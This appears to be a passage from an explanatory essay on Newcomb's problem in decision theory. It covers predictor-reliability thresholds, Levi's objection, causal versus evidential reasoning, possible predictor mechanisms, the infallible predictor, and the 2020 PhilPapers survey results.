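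Only the average of the predictor's accuracy rates for one-boxers and two-boxers matters, so one-boxing can have the higher expected value even if the predictor is almost always wrong about one group. Suppose it is right about every one-boxer but only 1% of two-boxers. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $991,000. But if the predictor predicts one-boxing for everybody, the average falls to 50%, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

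The threshold also depends on the prizes. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) reduced the larger prize to $10,000, which makes *r* 0.1 and raises the threshold to 0.55. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the same threshold for a simulated game with its own payoffs. In that game, the predictor reads a learning program's policy, meaning its probability of one-boxing, before the program acts. Because the policy affects the prediction, even a two-boxer can agree that a program benefits from having a one-boxing policy when the predictor reads it.

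Lewis used the low threshold to argue that Newcomb's problem is common. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners in separate rooms may each take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Each prisoner's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. The two need not be much alike for this to be a Newcomb problem, as long as each thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to choose as he does.

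According to *against newcomb* (2025), José Luis Bermúdez rejects the comparison because in a true prisoner's dilemma each prisoner treats the other's choice as independent of his own. He may be right about the definition, but a prisoner who thinks the other will probably choose as he does still faces Lewis's calculation.

### Levi's objection

In 1982 Isaac Levi pointed out that a predictor can be right about most of its forecasts without being right about most of the people who make each choice. The expected utility argument depends on reliability, the chance that the forecast is correct given the player's choice. A good record may show only forecast accuracy, the chance that the player makes the predicted choice given the forecast.

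Suppose that 100,000 people play. The predictor expects 99,990 of them to one-box and 10 to two-box, and 90% of each group do as it expects:

| | Took only the opaque box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: one-boxing | 89,991 | 9,999 |
| Forecast: two-boxing | 1 | 9 |

All but one of the 89,992 one-boxers receive the million, for an average of about $999,989. Of the 10,008 two-boxers, 9,999 find the opaque box full, so they average about $1,000,101. Two-boxing pays better, although 90% of the predictions of one-boxing and 90% of the predictions of two-boxing were correct. The predictor was right about fewer than one in a thousand two-boxers, and the average of its accuracy rates for one-boxers and two-boxers is about 50.04%, just under Lewis's threshold.

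The example needs a very lopsided population. If forecast accuracy stays at 90%, one-boxing pays more on average once the predictor expects 12 of the 100,000 to two-box instead of 10. A population as divided as Nozick's acquaintances were would be far less lopsided. But Levi's objection is about what the player can assume from the story, and being told only that most forecasts of each kind come true does not establish the reliability the player needs. Levi has been called a "no-boxer" because he thought the story as usually told supports neither choice.

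Levi had accused Horgan of confusing the two probabilities, and Craig reports Horgan's reply. Horgan conceded that the usual statement of the problem gives only forecast accuracy. But he took the story to imply also that almost everyone who took both boxes got $1,000, that almost everyone who took one got the million, and that the player knows this. He thought the two arguments conflict only on that reading, and he stipulated it to avoid further dispute.

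Richmond Campbell complained that the extra conditions make the problem useless as a test of the expected utility principle, since the player now just applies the principle. Craig replied that Nozick had included these conditions from the start, and he seems to be right. In his remark about the millionaires and the "shrewdies", Nozick groups people by what they chose, as one must to measure reliability. The two measures are also equal if the record has no errors and both kinds of player have taken part.

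*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) notes that someone facing a 90% reliable predictor might think its success with other people is irrelevant to him because he has an unusual characteristic, shared by less than a tenth of the population. This is harder to justify in Nozick's story, where the predictor has also forecast the player's own earlier choices and those of people like him.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, find that the same pair of probabilities fits two different games. In one game, the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the player sets only how likely he is to make each choice. One-boxing is best in this game if the predictor is accurate. In the other, the predictor fixes how likely it is to make each forecast, and the player chooses independently of the forecast, so two-boxing is best. The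 player cannot be in both games, because the predictor generally cannot be accurate if the player chooses independently of its forecast.

Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. The games do remain incompatible even if the predictor sometimes errs, but in the game that favours one-boxing, the predictor's accuracy must still exceed the 0.5005 threshold. And the other game does not capture the view of two-boxers such as Lewis, who accept that the choice and the forecast are correlated and take both boxes anyway.

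### Why two-boxers ignore the threshold

Two-boxers can accept this arithmetic and deny that it should guide the choice. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper formalized the two-boxers' position with a kind of expected utility that counts only an act's expected effects. Craig describes their example of King Solomon, who learns that adultery is a sign of lacking the inborn charisma that protects kings from revolts. As with the son in Nozick's disease example, abstaining would be good news for Solomon but could not change his genes.

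Applied to Newcomb's game, this means using the same probability of a full box for both choices, so two-boxing always comes out $1,000 ahead. The predictor's reliability does not affect the comparison, so Lewis takes both boxes "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be."

However, even a small chance that the choice influences the contents of the opaque box can make one-boxing better. Suppose the player thinks there is a probability *c* that his choice determines the contents, and that otherwise they are fixed. By Gibbard and Harper's method, one-boxing gains an expected *c* × $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000. It is better whenever *c* is above 0.001, so two-boxing is better only if the player is more than 99.9% sure that his choice has no influence on the box.

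### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers sometimes ask why, if two-boxers are so clever, they aren't rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replied that two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because there was none in the box when they chose. He wrote that the riches "were reserved for the irrational." Gibbard and Harper had already made the same point, that someone good at predicting irrational behaviour can reward it richly.

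Lewis then concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept that moral. They go by evidence, so they consider a choice rational if they can confidently expect a million dollars when they make it. Lewis imagined a predictor that announces it will fill the box only for people it expects to choose irrationally by this standard. If one-boxing were irrational, one-boxers would almost always find a million, which would make one-boxing rational. The same problem arises if two-boxing is the irrational choice. If neither choice is irrational, the box stays empty, and the extra $1,000 makes one-boxing irrational. Every case leads to a contradiction, so one-boxers can consistently treat their wealth as evidence of good judgment. Lewis, though a two-boxer, called the result "a standoff."

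Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, tried to explain the one-boxers' wealth without crediting it to good judgment. In his game "Bluecomb", an observer fills the opaque box for players who seem to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed players tend to take one box and other players tend to take both, the one-boxers will be much richer, though each of them gives up $1,000. Wells thinks Newcomb's one-boxers are rich for a similar reason: the predictor gives better opportunities to people with a certain kind of brain.

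Wells acknowledges that Bluecomb differs from Newcomb's problem. Players in Bluecomb know their eye colour, so they learn nothing more about the box from their choice, and the expected utility principle also favours two-boxing there. Newcomb's player does not know what the predictor found.

Arif Ahmed, a one-boxer, agrees that a fair comparison must give everyone equal opportunities, but he counts an outcome as an opportunity if the player's confidence in it varies with what he intends to do. All of Newcomb's players then have the same opportunities, as long as the predictor can err, and the one-boxers again come out richer. Jack Spencer, reviewing a 2018 collection that Ahmed edited, objects that a deluded person could gain such opportunities just by coming to believe that hard work will make him rich. He also thinks that choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 is clearly a better opportunity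 than choosing between nothing and $1,000.

Wells also built a game in which following the evidence makes people poorer, even though a fair coin gives everyone the same chances. A box contains either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the player can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor forecasts whether the player will pay. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and it predicts that the player won't pay, and turns the light off if the box holds the invoice and it predicts that he will. Otherwise it tosses a coin to set the light. The player can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to look.

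Someone who goes by evidence would pay for the box after seeing the light, whether it was on or off, because paying would be good news about what was inside. She can see at the start that this would be a mistake, so she pays the $2,000 to avoid looking. She loses $1,000 on average, while someone who goes by influence looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. This undermines any general claim that people who go by evidence end up richer, but it does not show that two-boxing is right in Newcomb's game.

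*Two-boxing is irrational* gives another argument for taking one box. Someone who has decided to take both expects only $1,000, and he aims to get more than he *would* get by taking one. The paper holds that such an aim justifies an act only if it leads to another aim that he can state without the word "would". For instance, a businessman who wants to earn more than his rival would have earned can aim to earn over a million if he believes the rival would have made a million. The two-boxer supposedly has no such further aim.

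A two-boxer might answer that he aims to have the visible $1,000 as well as whatever is in the other box, and that he can state this aim without using "would". A one-boxer will say that the visible $1,000 matters only as part of getting as much money as possible, and that he expects to get more by taking one box.

### How the predictor might work

Mackie asked what could make the predictor so successful. It might always put the money in the box and remove it through a hidden trapdoor if the player reaches for both boxes. The choice might affect the forecast backwards in time, or the predictor might learn from earlier rounds against the same player. In these cases the player's choices influence what he receives, so taking one box is sensible, and two-boxers can agree.

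In other cases the player has no real decision to make. The predictor might hypnotize people into choosing what it has forecast. Or it might know enough psychology to predict the choice from a person's character, which settles it whatever the reasons for and against. If past successes were luck, or if players can sometimes fool the predictor, Mackie thought it reasonable to take both boxes. The best strategy would be to seem like a one-boxer and then switch to both boxes at the last minute.

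This helps to explain why Mackie rejected the story. The player is supposed to have an open choice that does not affect what is in the box, and also good reason to expect the forecast to match whatever he chooses. Mackie found no mechanism that provides all of this. His case is strongest against a predictor that never errs. But the conflict requires a reliability of only 0.5005, and someone who knows the player slightly could be that reliable by noticing a trait that influences how the player weighs the arguments. The player would still be deliberating, and his choice would not affect what the other person had already noticed.

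*against newcomb* argues that nobody could rationally believe he was in such a game. A player can know that his act will match the forecast only if he knows both or knows a law that links them. If that law operates regardless of his deliberation, he has no decision to make, and if his deliberation can change the outcome, he can't be sure that his act will match the forecast.

This seems to ask too much. A person can be confident that two good clocks agree without knowing the time on either. If the predictor has been right about many people who deliberated, its record is evidence that deliberation does not usually make its predictions wrong. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* also points out that the game does not need a real predictor, because a player faces the problem as long as he believes that someone has predicted his choice.

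### A predictor that is never wrong

Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, reports a widespread view that if the player were certain the predictor would never err, the only rational policy would be to open just the opaque box. *Newcomb's perfect predictor*, by Hubin and Ross (1985), is about the infallible case. This Ross is Glenn Ross, not Benditt's co-author David Ross.

Craig quotes the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's deductive form of the backtracking argument for one-boxing, in which God is the predictor. Its first premise is that if the player were to take both boxes, God would have believed that he would. God would then have left the opaque box empty.

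The argument depends on that premise. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Gibbard and Harper called a predictor infallible if it is in fact always right. They kept the past fixed, as Lewis did, so they could reject the premise and still recommend two boxes. But they could not do so if the predictor were unable to err in any conceivable situation, as Craig believes God is. There would then be no situation in which the player takes both boxes and finds the million.

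*against newcomb* recounts how Horgan framed the disagreement about the infallible case as one about what the player has the power to do. Both sides describe the player as free to choose, but they disagree about which facts limit what he can achieve. A two-boxer argues that the contents are already settled, so the player has the power to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever they contain. A one-boxer argues that the player cannot make the forecast false, so the only results within his power are $1,000,000 with one box and $1,000 with two.

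Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is irrational to treat a predictor that is certain to be right as a special case, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. The calculations support him. Under the expected utility principle, each percentage point of reliability, including the last, adds $20,000 to the advantage of one-boxing. Under Gibbard and Harper's method, two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead at every level of reliability, as long as the choice does not influence the box's contents.

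A flawless record could still give a two-boxer a good reason to change his mind, because it might make him suspect a trapdoor or a predictor that sees the future. A probability slightly above one in a thousand that he is right would be enough. The record would give him reason to doubt his assumptions about how the game works, but it would not make certainty itself special.

*When to take one box, when to take two* leaves out the perfect predictor because it is hard to see how a player could be absolutely certain of facing one. The paper finds no consensus on how accurate the predictor should be, but notes that many people think 90% is enough to make one-boxing correct. It also recommends against assuming extremely high reliability if the problem is meant to teach us anything about practical decisions.

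### What philosophers chose in 2020

In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.0% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 30.8% gave other answers. These percentages cover 1,071 respondents and leave out 714 who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

Among respondents who picked a side, about 60% chose two boxes in the earlier survey by Bourget and Chalmers, and 56% did in 2020. But the 2020 survey reached a wider group. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that in the departments most comparable with the earlier sample, 43% chose two boxes and 28% one, which again gives two-boxers about 60%. Among the 48 decision theorists in the wider group, 73% chose two boxes and 21% one. The question didn't specify how reliable the predictor was, so we can't tell from the answers how many one-boxers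 would still leave the $1,000 if the predictor were right only 51% of the time.
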